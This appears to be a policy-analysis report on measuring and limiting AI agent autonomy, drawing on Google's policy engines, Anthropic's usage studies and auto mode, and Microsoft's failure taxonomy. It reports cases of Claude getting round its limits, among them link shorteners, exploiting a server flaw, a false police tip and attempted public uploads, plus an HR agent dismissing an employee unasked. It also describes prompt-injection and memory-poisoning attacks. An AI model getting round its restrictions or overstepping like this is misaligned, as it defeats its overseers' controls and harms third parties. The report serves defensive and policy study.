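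A law could therefore use the engine's limit, provided the law specifies the period, the account and the total. Like OpenAI's scope of autonomy, though, the limit depends on the deployer's rule, so one agent can have a different limit at each company that uses it.

### Facts about an action and judgments about it

A policy engine needs information about each action, and some of it is easy to record. A purchase request includes the price, a tool's developer knows whether the tool only reads data or also changes it, and logs show whether the agent has recently processed a document from a source flagged as suspicious. Chuvakin explains that Google's engines use "action manifests," which record properties such as an action's effects and the types of data it handles. In Chuvakin's example, a user asks an agent to deploy a virtual machine, but an attacker's hidden text diverts it to deleting every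 database. The engine recognizes the deletion from the manifest and blocks it.

Many tools lack usable records of this kind. Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, lets developers mark a tool as read-only or destructive. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found that 58.8% of 2,766 tools had no such marks. Each server, the program that provides the tools, marked either all of its tools or none. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) examined 98,291 tools and found the "destructive" field filled in for 65.8% of them. But the field has meaning only for tools that aren't read-only, and only 12.9% of the tools had a value that applied. Gemini CLI can match its rules to a tool's read-only mark, so a missing or careless mark could weaken a well-written rule. Tool developers also write these marks themselves, and Díaz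 and colleagues warn about deceptive descriptions on third-party tools.

Reversibility is harder to record than price because it depends on the circumstances. Deleting a file is reversible if a backup exists, and a purchase may be reversible for 30 days and then final. Even so, disagreements may be fairly rare. Human annotators audited 60 tools for *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) and disagreed with the study's label on whether a tool was destructive in only five cases. They judged those five actions, such as renaming a project, to be reversible or harmless.

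Purpose, intent and risk tolerance aren't properties of the action. Díaz and colleagues point out that sending an email after reading a document is sometimes what the user wants, as when the user asked for a summary, and sometimes data theft. The tool and the recorded properties are the same in both cases. Users may never have thought about their risk tolerance. A deployer can ask them to choose a spending limit, but the engine then enforces that limit, which may not match how the user feels about a particular purchase.

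The system can also treat a judgment as a fact. Google Cloud gives the example of a rule that forbids starting a marketing campaign without a manager's approval. A user types that a named vice president has approved the $50,000 budget, the engine finds this statement in the conversation, and the campaign goes ahead. The engine has checked only that someone claimed approval, which is much easier to verify than the approval itself.

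Google Cloud advises rule writers to use exact limits, because a language model handles "$50 limit" better than words like "reasonable" or "expensive." It also advises against "angry shoppers," which is subjective, and "business hours," which is undefined without a time zone.

### Who works out what the user wants

Díaz and colleagues acknowledge that comprehensive policies for a vast range of actions are complex to write and hard to scale, and that a fixed rule can block a legitimate action or allow a harmful one in a situation its writer didn't foresee. They therefore add a second layer of defense that uses AI models. Developers train the agent's model on examples of attacks, smaller "guard" models look for signs of attack, and a model may predict whether a plan will end badly. This layer handles context better, but Díaz and colleagues say it can't provide absolute guarantees.

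Under the limited powers principle, an agent's permissions should match the user's current intent, and developers should be able to enforce its limits. It is difficult to meet both requirements because the policy engine, which can enforce limits, is poor at interpreting intent, and the models that can interpret intent can't guarantee enforcement.

Willison likes the first layer, partly because asking for confirmation only on risky actions spares users the constant prompts that get them into the habit of clicking "yes." He also strongly approves of observability. But he finds it hard to imagine how permissions that change with the task could work well in practice. The only method he can think of is to have more AI adjust them, and an attacker's hidden instructions could influence that AI too.

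Díaz and colleagues' partial reply is that hard limits still contain the worst case when the second layer fails. Two other Google researchers, Tsai and Bagdasarian, offer a better one in *Contextual Agent Security* (2025). In their system, Conseca, a language model writes a short policy for each task. The model sees only the user's request and information that the developer trusts, such as a list of email addresses, so a malicious email can't influence it. Ordinary code then enforces the policy. For a request to answer urgent work emails, the policy let the agent send messages only from the user's account, only to work addresses and only with "urgent" in the subject line, and forbade deleting anything.

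Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 office tasks, such as backing up important files. The agent completed an average of 14 tasks with no policy, 12.2 under a fixed rule that blocked only deletion, 12 with Conseca, and none under a fixed rule that blocked every change. They also planted an email asking for copies of all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities. The unrestricted agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort emails. With Conseca, the agent could forward them only when the user had asked it to carry out the tasks in urgent emails.

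These are early results from an older model on tasks that the researchers invented. They acknowledge that the policy depends on how well the model understands what the user wants. And because the model can't see untrusted material, it can't predict which actions a request like "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email" will need. Still, Conseca addresses Willison's specific worry for many ordinary tasks. It also produces a written list of an agent's powers for one task, which an assessor could inspect before the agent acts.

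Google Cloud has since turned the idea into a product. UMass, Bagdasarian's university, reports in *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise* that the Conseca design now serves as the platform's semantic policy engine. In Google Cloud's account, however, a language model judges every tool call as it happens, comparing it with the user's request, the conversation so far and rules in plain English, without translating those rules into code. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*, describes a finance agent that reads a planning document with hidden text telling it to delete drafts. The agent has permission to delete drafts, but the model blocks the call because the user didn't ask for it.

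This matches permissions to intent, as Díaz and colleagues wanted, but much of Willison's objection applies again. Pogorelec quotes a Google engineer, Deepti Sehrawat, who warns that verdicts "may vary" because a language model produces them, and who recommends using the product alongside other controls. The agent's effective powers are harder to measure than under Conseca because they consist of whatever the judge would allow, which nobody can list beforehand.

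### Whose limits, and what Google has added since

Adam Shostack, a specialist in threat modeling, found the second principle obvious. "Really? Thank you so much!" he wrote in *Google's approach to AI Agents* on the Shostack + Friends Blog, though he admitted that he was being snarky and that nobody seemed to have made the point for MCP. The general principle is obvious, but its requirements that permissions adjust to the task and have an enforceable maximum are not, and they account for most of the difficulty.

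Shostack's other criticisms are harder to answer. He wanted the guidance to be clearer about who has to do what, since it mixes work for Google with work for its customers. *Focus on Agents* now partly does this by naming who can implement each control. He also found the word "alignment" confusing. Díaz and colleagues use it for actions that reasonably match the user's intent, but Shostack asks whose interests count if the travel company Expedia uses Google's Gemini model to sell him a ticket. Limits on the agent's powers are ambiguous in the same way, because Expedia decides the agent's purpose and the traveler supplies the intent. In Google Cloud's product, a tool call must satisfy both the company's rules and the user's request, but the company can turn off the check on the user's request. Shostack still thinks the guidance is useful for anyone deploying agents.

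Díaz and colleagues promised a "comprehensive whitepaper" with more technical detail, but it doesn't seem to have appeared by December 2026. The closest paper is *Beyond Zero*, by Valente and Zalewski, which covers human employees as well as agents and isn't described as the promised sequel. They propose deciding access for each action on each resource. Fixed policies set a baseline, and an AI system above them can allow an action, deny it or issue a challenge, such as asking for a justification or a manager's approval. The decision can depend on the user's job, current assignments and recent behavior. An agent could therefore lose access to a document because its user had been opening unusual files, even if the agent itself hadn't changed.

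Matching permissions to context remains a research problem inside Google too. In October 2026, Bagdasarian and Marco Gruteser introduced a workshop report on the subject in Google Research's *Open and Emergent Problems in Agentic Privacy and Security* and listed open questions at the system, model and user levels.

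## Anthropic's framework and its measurements of autonomy in use (2025–2026)

Google's limits describe what an agent may do, but not how much of that freedom people give it in daily work. Two users with identical settings can supervise an agent quite differently. Anthropic can observe some of this through its own products. Its August 2025 framework for trustworthy agents contains no measurements, but the company began publishing them in 2026.

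### A balance without levels

Under the framework's five principles, developers should keep humans in control while letting agents work autonomously, make agents' behavior visible to users, keep agents in line with human values and expectations, protect privacy when agents carry information between tasks, and secure agents against attack. Anthropic explains the principles mostly through examples. An agent told to "organize my files" might delete files it takes for duplicates and rebuild the whole folder structure. An agent that learns of one department's confidential plans might mention them while helping another.

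Under the first principle, autonomy makes agents valuable, but people should keep control over how an agent pursues their goals, particularly before high-stakes decisions. For example, if an expense-management agent notices that a company spends too much on software subscriptions, the company would probably want a say before the agent cancels any.

Anthropic's framework doesn't define levels of agent autonomy or human oversight. It says the right balance between them "varies dramatically across scenarios" and leaves each deployer to work out which decisions are high-stakes. Canceling a payroll system, for example, has higher stakes than canceling an unused $10 design tool. Google's guidance is more specific, giving example thresholds of $100 and $500 for when software should ask the user or block a purchase.

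The concrete part of the framework describes Claude Code, which in August 2025 asked for permission by default before changing anything, though users could grant lasting permission for routine tasks. In the framework and its follow-up, the three permission settings in the Claude apps ("always allow," "needs approval" and "block") come closest to levels, and two people reading the same settings screen should agree on which setting applies. But each setting covers one action, and Anthropic gives no rule for combining them into a grade for the agent.

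In its April 2026 follow-up, Anthropic described another form of approval, Plan Mode. Some tasks take dozens of actions, and users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated approval prompts. In Plan Mode, Claude shows the user its whole plan before acting. The user can edit the plan, approve it and still step in later.

Plan Mode makes autonomy harder to grade. If a task requires 30 file changes, a user who approves each change answers 30 prompts, while a user in Plan Mode might answer one. Counting approvals would make the second agent seem far more autonomous, but the second user may have read and corrected the plan while the first clicked "yes" 30 times without looking. Any definition based on human approval needs to specify whether approving a plan counts as approving its steps, and Anthropic's doesn't. Subagents, copies of Claude that work in parallel on parts of a task, raise a similar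 problem because users can no longer follow the work as a single thread. Anthropic is still exploring how people should oversee them.

### What counts as an agent, and as autonomy

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), by Miles McCain, Thomas Millar and colleagues, uses two sources of data. The first is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from thousands of customers of the public API, the interface through which other companies build Claude into their own products. Anthropic cannot reliably link separate API requests into sessions, so the researchers could only examine each call individually, with the instructions and conversation that came with it. The second source is Claude Code, where they could follow whole sessions, but only in one product that people use overwhelmingly for software engineering. Privacy constraints kept the researchers from inspecting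 the material themselves, so many of the measures rely on Claude to classify it.

For this study, an agent is any AI system with tools that let it take actions. The definition in the April follow-up is narrower because the model must decide for itself how to reach the goal, without following a fixed script. A program that has Claude file every incoming message with the same function call would be an agent under the February definition but not the April one. The February definition is much easier to apply because it only requires checking whether a record contains a tool call. However, the sample probably includes many calls from systems that Anthropic would no longer call agents.

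Anthropic uses "autonomy" informally to mean the degree to which an agent operates independently of human direction and oversight, without attempting a formal definition. An agent can have much of one and little of the other. A nightly job that works through a fixed checklist has detailed direction and no oversight, while a programmer who tells an agent to "make this faster" and then watches every step gives it little direction and close oversight. The informal definition doesn't determine which agent is more autonomous, and some of the study's measures concern direction while others concern oversight.

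In a footnote to the definition, the researchers write that autonomy emerges from a deployment and is not a fixed property of a model or system. It depends on the model's behavior, how the user supervises the model, and the product's design. Other researchers had already called autonomy a design decision separate from capability, but in Anthropic's account the designer doesn't control it alone, because users change how they supervise as they gain experience.

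If that is right, nobody can determine a model's autonomy when it is released, and a rule that applied above a certain degree of autonomy would have to apply to a particular deployment over some period, not to the model itself. Anthropic draws the milder conclusion that tests before release can't fully characterize autonomy and that developers should build ways to monitor agents in use.

### How long Claude works before it stops

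Turn duration is the time between when Claude Code starts working and when it stops because it has finished, it has a question or the user interrupts it. The median is about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months. The 99.9th percentile, the duration that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It has declined somewhat since mid-January. Anthropic suggests this is partly because the number of users doubled by mid-February and partly because people returned from the holidays to more tightly defined work.

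Software can log turn duration in minutes without anyone's judgment, but Anthropic calls it an imperfect proxy for autonomy. Anthropic's Fast Mode generates output 2.5 times as quickly, so it would cut a 45-minute turn spent entirely on generating output to 18 minutes, with the same work done and the same lack of supervision. Subagents also shorten turns by working in parallel, while a command that hangs for 20 minutes adds 20 minutes of apparent autonomy. Turn duration seems best suited to showing trends within one product.

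The rise was smooth across model releases. The researchers would expect sharp jumps if autonomy depended purely on capability, so they infer that existing models could handle more autonomy than they exercise. They call this gap a "deployment overhang."

The smooth rise is fairly weak evidence for this. Users need time to discover what a new model can do, so better models could also produce a gradual increase. The study's second piece of evidence is usage by Anthropic's own staff. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Autonomy and success rose together, but the models were also improving during those months. The third piece of evidence is an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a human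 nearly five hours. The researchers warn that this figure and turn duration aren't directly comparable, since METR's hours describe how difficult a task is for people. A user who leaves an agent alone for several hours would also presumably want a success rate above 50%. There may well be an overhang, but these measurements don't show how large it is.

### Approvals and interruptions

Users of Claude Code can turn on full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in roughly 20% of them, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. This is the clearest measure in the study because it records a setting and requires no interpretation.

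The cause of the increase is less clear. Anthropic describes a steady accumulation of trust, but adds that the default at the time was manual approval, so some users may just have been changing the setting to suit their preferences. The curve may also reflect different people at different session counts. It covers only users who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to let an agent run from the start.

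Counting only users with full auto-approval also misses those who grant nearly the same freedom in other ways. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), which has newer usage data, reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) to run without a prompt. Five percent allowed any command, and another 43% had rules such as "always allow Python." A Python rule grants nearly as much freedom as allowing any command, because a Python program can delete files or send data as easily as the shell can, yet a user with that rule still appears to require approval. Google's lists of permissions have the same problem, since a harmless-looking entry can grant a great deal of power.

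Interruptions also rise with experience, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. The researchers interpret the two trends as a change of strategy, in which new users check each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude run and step in when something goes wrong. This complicates the framework's idea of a balance between autonomy and human control, because experienced users give the agent more freedom and also intervene more often.

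The published interruption rate is per turn, however, and a turn with more actions gives users more chances to interrupt. If users interrupted 1% of actions regardless of experience, they would interrupt about 5% of five-action turns and almost 10% of ten-action turns, so the rate could nearly double without anyone watching more closely. Anthropic acknowledges another possibility, that experienced users take on harder tasks that need more human input.

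Users also interrupt for mixed reasons, and only some interruptions are oversight in the sense that matters for safety. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions, and the largest group, 32%, supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

Claude also stops on its own. It asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and its stops increase faster with complexity than users' interruptions do. The researchers see this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warn that it may not stop at the right moments. Claude stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and to get approval before acting in 11%. In another 12% it lacked a password or other access, so it stopped more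 because it couldn't continue than out of caution.

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user or an administrator has chosen another setting. By late October, the company was about to extend this default to most Claude apps. In auto mode, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe) checks each tool call and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user. If the auto-approval measurement were repeated today, the results would reflect the new default at least as much as users' trust, because new users who never change the settings now give the agent freedom that they once had to choose.

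### Single actions on the public API

The researchers had Claude judge whether a human was involved in each tool call they sampled from the public API. Claude found some human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of calls on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Across the sample, 73% of calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval.

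Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound. In the researchers' check of the method, Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. Many transcripts contain text from a person who isn't directing the agent, such as a user whose message the agent is moderating. Moderating a message is a fairly simple task, so these errors could be more common on simple tasks and explain part of the gap between 87% and 67%.

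The 73% figure is an upper bound only on the human involvement visible in the transcripts. Errors in the transcripts raise the estimate, but hidden reviews lower it. The researchers point out that a customer's staff may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. For example, an insurer's agent could look fully automated even though a clerk reads the letters it drafts before they are mailed.

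Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is still about 8,000 calls in the sample. And the percentage depends heavily on the denominator, because an agent may read dozens of files before it sends one email. If each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance that a run of 100 calls contained at least one would be

$$1 - 0.992^{100} \approx 0.55$$

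The true share is probably lower, since irreversible actions are likely to cluster in certain deployments. But Anthropic can't reconstruct runs from its API data, so the study can't show how often an agent takes an irreversible action during a job. The sample also contains more calls from long jobs, and software engineering makes up nearly half of it. Most code edits are easy to reverse, so the percentage could rise as agents spread to other kinds of work.

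### Scores from 1 to 10

The study's most direct attempt to grade autonomy is a score from 1 to 10 that Claude gave each tool call on the public API. A low score means that the agent appears to follow explicit human instructions, and a high score that it operates independently. Claude also scored risk, from 1 for actions that would have no consequences if they went wrong to 10 for actions that could cause substantial harm. The researchers then grouped similar calls and averaged the scores. These are some of the groups at the extremes:

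| Group of tool calls | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Security tests of credential theft, disguised as development | 8.3 | 3.3 |
| Routine checks that a system is running | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Backdoors that steal access keys, disguised as development | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Cryptocurrency trades for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Automatic meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Bug fixes to live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |
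| Retrieval of patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |

The autonomy scores seem to depend more on whether a person is absent than on how much the agent is free to decide. Routine system checks and meeting reminders both score above 7.5, presumably because nobody asks for each one. Yet a routine check involves few decisions, and ordinary scheduling software has sent meeting reminders for decades. A customer-service agent that worked out an unusual refund while a manager watched might score lower, although it had more to decide.

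The researchers deliberately avoided rigid criteria for each level so that Claude could consider factors they hadn't anticipated. They therefore describe the scores as comparative indicators, more useful for ranking actions than for interpreting individually. But some rankings are surprising. Claude rated unattended cryptocurrency trading as less risky than deploying bug fixes, though the researchers couldn't tell whether the trades were real. Another rater without fixed criteria could reasonably reverse that order. Averaging the scores has the same problem as averaging Presgraves's levels. The only rater also belongs to the same family of models as the agents it grades.

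The scores are relevant to the claim in Google's guidance that more autonomy means more harm. The high-autonomy groups in the table are mostly low in risk, and across the whole sample risk clustered near the bottom of the scale while autonomy varied widely. These results don't show that autonomy is harmless, because customers may be cautious and give agents freedom mainly where little can go wrong. The analysis also drops groups with too few customers or calls, so a rare and dangerous use wouldn't show up. Many of the riskiest groups are probably security evaluations, so the access-key backdoors, the only group in the table that scores high on both risk and autonomy, may not have threatened anyone.

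In August, Anthropic compared auto mode with manual approval using a scale with clearer levels than its February one. The scale rated harm from 0 to 10, with examples for three points: leaking a company's entire source code was a 10, deleting rows from a production database was a 7, and overwriting a scratch file was a 0. A second scale rated how explicitly the user had asked for the action, which separates harm that users requested from harm that the agent caused with less direction. This is better for assigning responsibility than the February scale because it links the agent's independence to a particular outcome. However, a model again did the rating, and only after the event.

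### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), published in June, measured direction, the other half of autonomy. Zoe Hitzig, Maxim Massenkoff and colleagues analyzed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A classifier identified the meaningful decisions in each session, labeled each one as planning (what to do and when the work is finished) or execution (which files to change, what code to write), and attributed it to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

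This is probably closer to what most people mean by autonomy than the length of a turn. The researchers also keep the two shares separate, which matters because a combined figure would depend on how finely the classifier divides the work. Suppose the user makes 7 of a session's 10 planning decisions. If the classifier finds 10 execution decisions and credits the user with 2, the user has made 45% of all decisions. If it counts smaller choices in the same session and finds 40 execution decisions, 8 of them made by the user, the user's share falls to 30%.

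The study also counts the actions that follow each prompt, which averaged about 10 and sometimes exceeded 100. Claude took about eight actions per turn where users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 where Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions. Claude also rated how expert each user seemed at the task, and prompts from novices typically led to about five actions, compared with 12 for experts. The difference persisted in comparisons of similar work that adjusted for model family. This supports the February claim that autonomy is a property of a deployment, because the same product acts more independently for some people than for others.

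The classifier's judgments about who made each decision have been checked only against other models. Hitzig and colleagues report that their classifiers agree with a stronger reference model on the majority of sessions. They consider human labeling impractical because sessions can be too long and complex. Automatic records don't show who made a decision, but they do show whether a session changed code, so the researchers could use them to check that simpler judgment. More than 90% of the sessions the classifier labeled as changing code did contain code changes.

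The Claude Code measurements from February and June also leave out non-interactive use, in which programs run the agent with nobody at the keyboard. They therefore don't cover supervision in the deployments where people are least likely to be watching. In June, Anthropic described non-interactive use as a substantial share of activity and made measuring it a priority.

### Whether rules should require approval

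Anthropic's one firm piece of policy advice in the February study is that it is too early to require specific patterns of interaction, such as human approval of every action. Its researchers think such requirements would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. They would rather policymakers focus on whether people can effectively monitor an agent and intervene.

Anthropic has an interest in this advice because it sells agents, and compulsory approvals would make them slower to use. It reported in August that auto-mode users among its business customers completed about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review). Outsiders can't check most of the usage data. These are reasons to look closely at the evidence, though they don't make the advice wrong.

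The February study provides little evidence about safety. It found that experienced users stop approving each action, but did not compare how often things went wrong with and without approval. Its finding therefore doesn't show that requiring approval for each action is a bad rule.

The August data are much stronger. Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans it presented, which suggests that people read some requests. Anthropic also commissioned a controlled experiment with 1,053 paid testers who thought they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

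The testers worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose, so people might be more careful on real projects. But Microsoft's red team also wore users down with approval requests when it attacked real systems. Among real Claude Code sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work.

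It seems fairly clear that requiring approval for every action is a poor rule, but it doesn't follow that lawmakers should avoid requiring approval for particular actions. The experiment suggests that people stop paying attention when prompts are frequent. If 0.8% of calls are irreversible, a rule covering only those would produce about one prompt for every 125 calls. OpenAI's 2023 paper and Google's guidance both recommend approval for important or irreversible actions. Anthropic's framework calls for human control before high-stakes decisions, and the company still advises users of auto mode to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. A law requiring a person to confirm bank transfers above $10,000 would prescribe an interaction pattern, and nothing in Anthropic's data is evidence against such a law.

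Anthropic's preferred standard is also harder to check. An inspector can check a log to see whether someone approved a transfer. To decide whether someone was in a position to intervene, the inspector would have to know whether that person could see what the agent was doing, had a working way to stop it, and had time to act before the effects became permanent. A user who starts a two-hour job and goes to lunch may meet the first two conditions and fail the third. Anthropic's aim is probably the better one, but lawmakers would have to write the test themselves.

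Auto mode also complicates regulation by degree of autonomy. On Anthropic's informal definition, a session in auto mode is more autonomous than one with manual approval, because software has replaced the human reviewer. If the August results hold up, it is also safer. A rule that became stricter as human oversight decreased would push deployers toward manual approval, which caught 13.6% of dangerous commands.

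### When an agent gets around its limits

Permission settings describe what an agent does only if the agent follows them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude did not. Sometimes it worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to get past limits in its tool for fetching web pages. In other cases it exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic judges that the cases it has found had minimal impact and considers them significantly less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it disclosed in July and September.

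An assessor who graded the agent by the limits on its fetching tool would have underestimated what it could do. Google's guidance warns that an attacker can turn a harmless-looking permission to another use, but in these cases the agent itself found a way around the limits. An agent can also look for a workaround when a permitted action fails. In one case from the August announcement, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site until auto mode blocked it.

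A single permission can also cover actions with very different consequences. Web access, for example, may let an agent fill in forms as well as read pages. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a homicide tip claiming to have seen someone matching a description. Anthropic has since restricted some kinds of internet access while it tests its models.

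These cases come from Anthropic's evaluations and internal use, so they don't show how often agents get around their limits in customers' products. Even if workarounds are rare, an assessor who uses a list of permissions to measure an agent's autonomy would have to test whether the limits hold, and retest when the model changes, because a new model may find a workaround that the old one missed.

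## Microsoft's five agent capabilities and its list of failure modes (2025–2026)

Microsoft's AI Red Team tests whether an agent's limits hold. In April 2025 it published a list of 27 ways agents can fail, along with five capabilities that agents tend to have. Bryan and colleagues chose these capabilities to show where failures are likely to occur. The capabilities resemble dimensions of agency, but none has a scale.

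### How the red team built the list

The team started from the World Economic Forum's definition of agents as "autonomous systems that sense and act upon their environment to achieve goals." It interviewed agent developers outside Microsoft, then worked with the company's research, security, responsible AI and product groups. The systems that fit the definition ranged from single agents that follow set steps at a user's request to groups of agents that respond to events and have wide latitude in what they do. The team then attacked existing systems, reviewed their code and threat models, and studied research on systems not yet built.

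When Microsoft announced the taxonomy, it put the failures found in its own agents first and described the interviews as a way to refine the list. But a year later, it called the first version "largely forward-looking." The 2025 list is therefore better read as informed prediction than as a record of past failures.

Bryan and colleagues call their method a failure mode and effects analysis, a technique that engineers have long used in aerospace and manufacturing. They often score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores. The red team published no scores, which was probably sensible because it had little data on frequency. Its entries describe a failure and give a sample scenario, with few comparisons between failures. For example, the team considers prompt injection potentially the most significant failure for agents.

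### Five capabilities and six patterns

The expense agent from earlier sections could have all five capabilities:

| Capability | What the agent can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Make decisions and act on its own to achieve an objective | Choosing a category for a receipt |
| Environment observation | Take in information about its surroundings | Reading the message that flags a hotel charge |
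| Environment interaction | Change the state of its surroundings | Submitting a claim |
| Memory | Keep information over short or long periods | Recalling the user's department from last month |
| Collaboration | Work with other agents | Asking a second agent to convert currencies |

The list of capabilities distinguishes between agents less than it seems to. A system that meets the World Economic Forum's definition of an agent is autonomous, senses its environment and acts on it, so it has the first three capabilities. Five yes-or-no answers allow $2^5 = 32$ combinations, but only $2^2 = 4$ fit the definition, because only memory and collaboration can vary. An expense agent and a share-trading agent that both have memory but not collaboration would get identical answers.

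Bryan and colleagues also describe six common patterns, and one system can fit several of them. A user-driven agent starts when someone asks it to, while an event-driven agent watches for events and starts by itself. A declarative agent follows a path that the user has set. An evaluative agent works out its own path to a goal, which Bryan and colleagues describe as "higher autonomy." A user-collaborative agent works alongside a person and may ask for the next step. A multi-agent system divides the work among several agents, which may form a hierarchy, seek consensus as equals or run on separate systems, as in a swarm of drones.

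The contrast between declarative and evaluative agents is the clearest sign that autonomy comes in degrees. Other entries refer to "a high degree of autonomy" or "significant autonomy" without specifying how much.

The patterns separate who starts the work from who decides how to do it, which Anthropic's 1-to-10 autonomy scores combined. In Microsoft's terms, a system that sends automatic meeting reminders is event-driven and declarative, while a research agent that a person launches with a broad question is user-driven and evaluative. An agent that is both event-driven and evaluative is more autonomous than either of these, but the patterns don't rank the reminder system against the research agent.

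Many agents would also fall between declarative and evaluative. The expense agent follows a routine for most receipts and works out its own path only when the system rejects a hotel charge. A rater would have to decide whether one such exception makes the whole agent evaluative.

### From capabilities to failures

Ten of the 27 failures, such as an attacker adding a malicious agent to a group, are new with agents. The other 17 also occur in other AI systems, and for each of these Bryan and colleagues explain "why it is of increased risk" in an agent. They mention autonomy in nine of these explanations and memory in three.

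One entry covers misinterpreted instructions. A user discussing a single database record tells the agent to "get rid of it," and the agent deletes the whole table. A chatbot could misread the same sentence, but it would only give a wrong reply. The taxonomy attributes the extra risk to "greater autonomy and trust," especially when the agent can decide without human intervention.

Another entry, on incorrect permissions, concerns the risk from an agent's access. In its example, an agent reviews confidential personnel data and gives staff only a list of tasks based on it, until someone persuades it to hand over the data as well. Bryan and colleagues expect agents to need broader access than earlier systems, and they warn that permissions can chain when several agents work together. An assessor could check part of this risk before launch by listing the records that the agent can read and its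 users can't. The number of records would be an imperfect measure, because one salary file may matter more than many meeting notes.

Resource exhaustion is the easiest of these failures to quantify. In the taxonomy's example, an attacker gets a system to call its own reviewing agent 100,000 times, which uses up capacity that others need. The taxonomy attributes this to the reduced role of people, who might otherwise have noticed. A deployer could prevent it by capping calls, without deciding how autonomous the system is.

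The words "increased" and "greater" in these explanations compare agents with earlier generative AI. Knowing whether a system has a capability is enough for that comparison, because agents have it and simple chatbots don't. A regulator would need more information to decide which of two agents is riskier and should face heavier duties. The explanations are expert reasoning about what happens once something goes wrong, so they don't conflict with Anthropic's finding that most highly autonomous actions carry little risk.

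### Excessive agency

Bryan and colleagues' list includes excessive agency, a failure in which an agent receives "insufficient scoping and direction" and so acts "beyond what is expected of the agent." In their example, a manager asks a human-resources agent for advice on helping an underperforming employee. The agent, which has access to every function of the HR system, decides that dismissal is the best solution and processes it without consulting the manager.

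Whether agency is excessive here depends on the gap between what the agent did and what people expected, not on a set amount of agency. If the manager had decided on the dismissal and asked the agent to process it, the agent could have taken the same steps in the same system and done its job correctly. Two agents with identical capabilities and permissions can therefore differ in whether their agency is excessive.

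Someone therefore has to write down what is expected of the agent before it runs. If its written scope were "give advice, change no records," two people reading the log would agree that it had gone too far. But the entry covers insufficiently scoped agents, which are the least likely to have written expectations.

The definition doesn't specify whose expectation counts. This hardly matters in the HR example, because nobody would take a request for advice as an order to fire someone. It would matter if the agent had booked a meeting with the employee or placed a warning on file. The manager might welcome the meeting, the employee might object to the warning, and the HR department might consider both outside the agent's job.

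The example also combines three faults that an assessor would find at different times: the agent had more access than an adviser needs, its instructions were vague, and it took a drastic action. The excess access is visible before launch. Without the termination function, the agent could not have dismissed anyone, however badly it reasoned, which is the argument for least privilege in Google's guidance. A rule against permissions that an agent's stated purpose doesn't require would probably be easier to enforce than a rule against excessive agency. But the rule would depend on how the purpose is stated, and "help managers with people issues" could justify almost any permission.

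The labels also overlap. An assessor could file the dismissal under misinterpreted instructions, since the agent treated a question as a task. Bryan and colleagues don't report any test of whether independent readers would assign the same incident to the same entry. The overlap does little harm in threat modeling, because a careful team would examine both possibilities. It would distort a regulator's incident statistics, because one company might report 20 incidents as excessive agency and another might report 20 similar ones as misinterpreted instructions.

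### When having a memory isn't a yes-or-no matter

Memory poisoning means planting false information or instructions in an agent's memory. According to the taxonomy, the central role of memory in agents makes the attack more likely, and their autonomy makes it more damaging.

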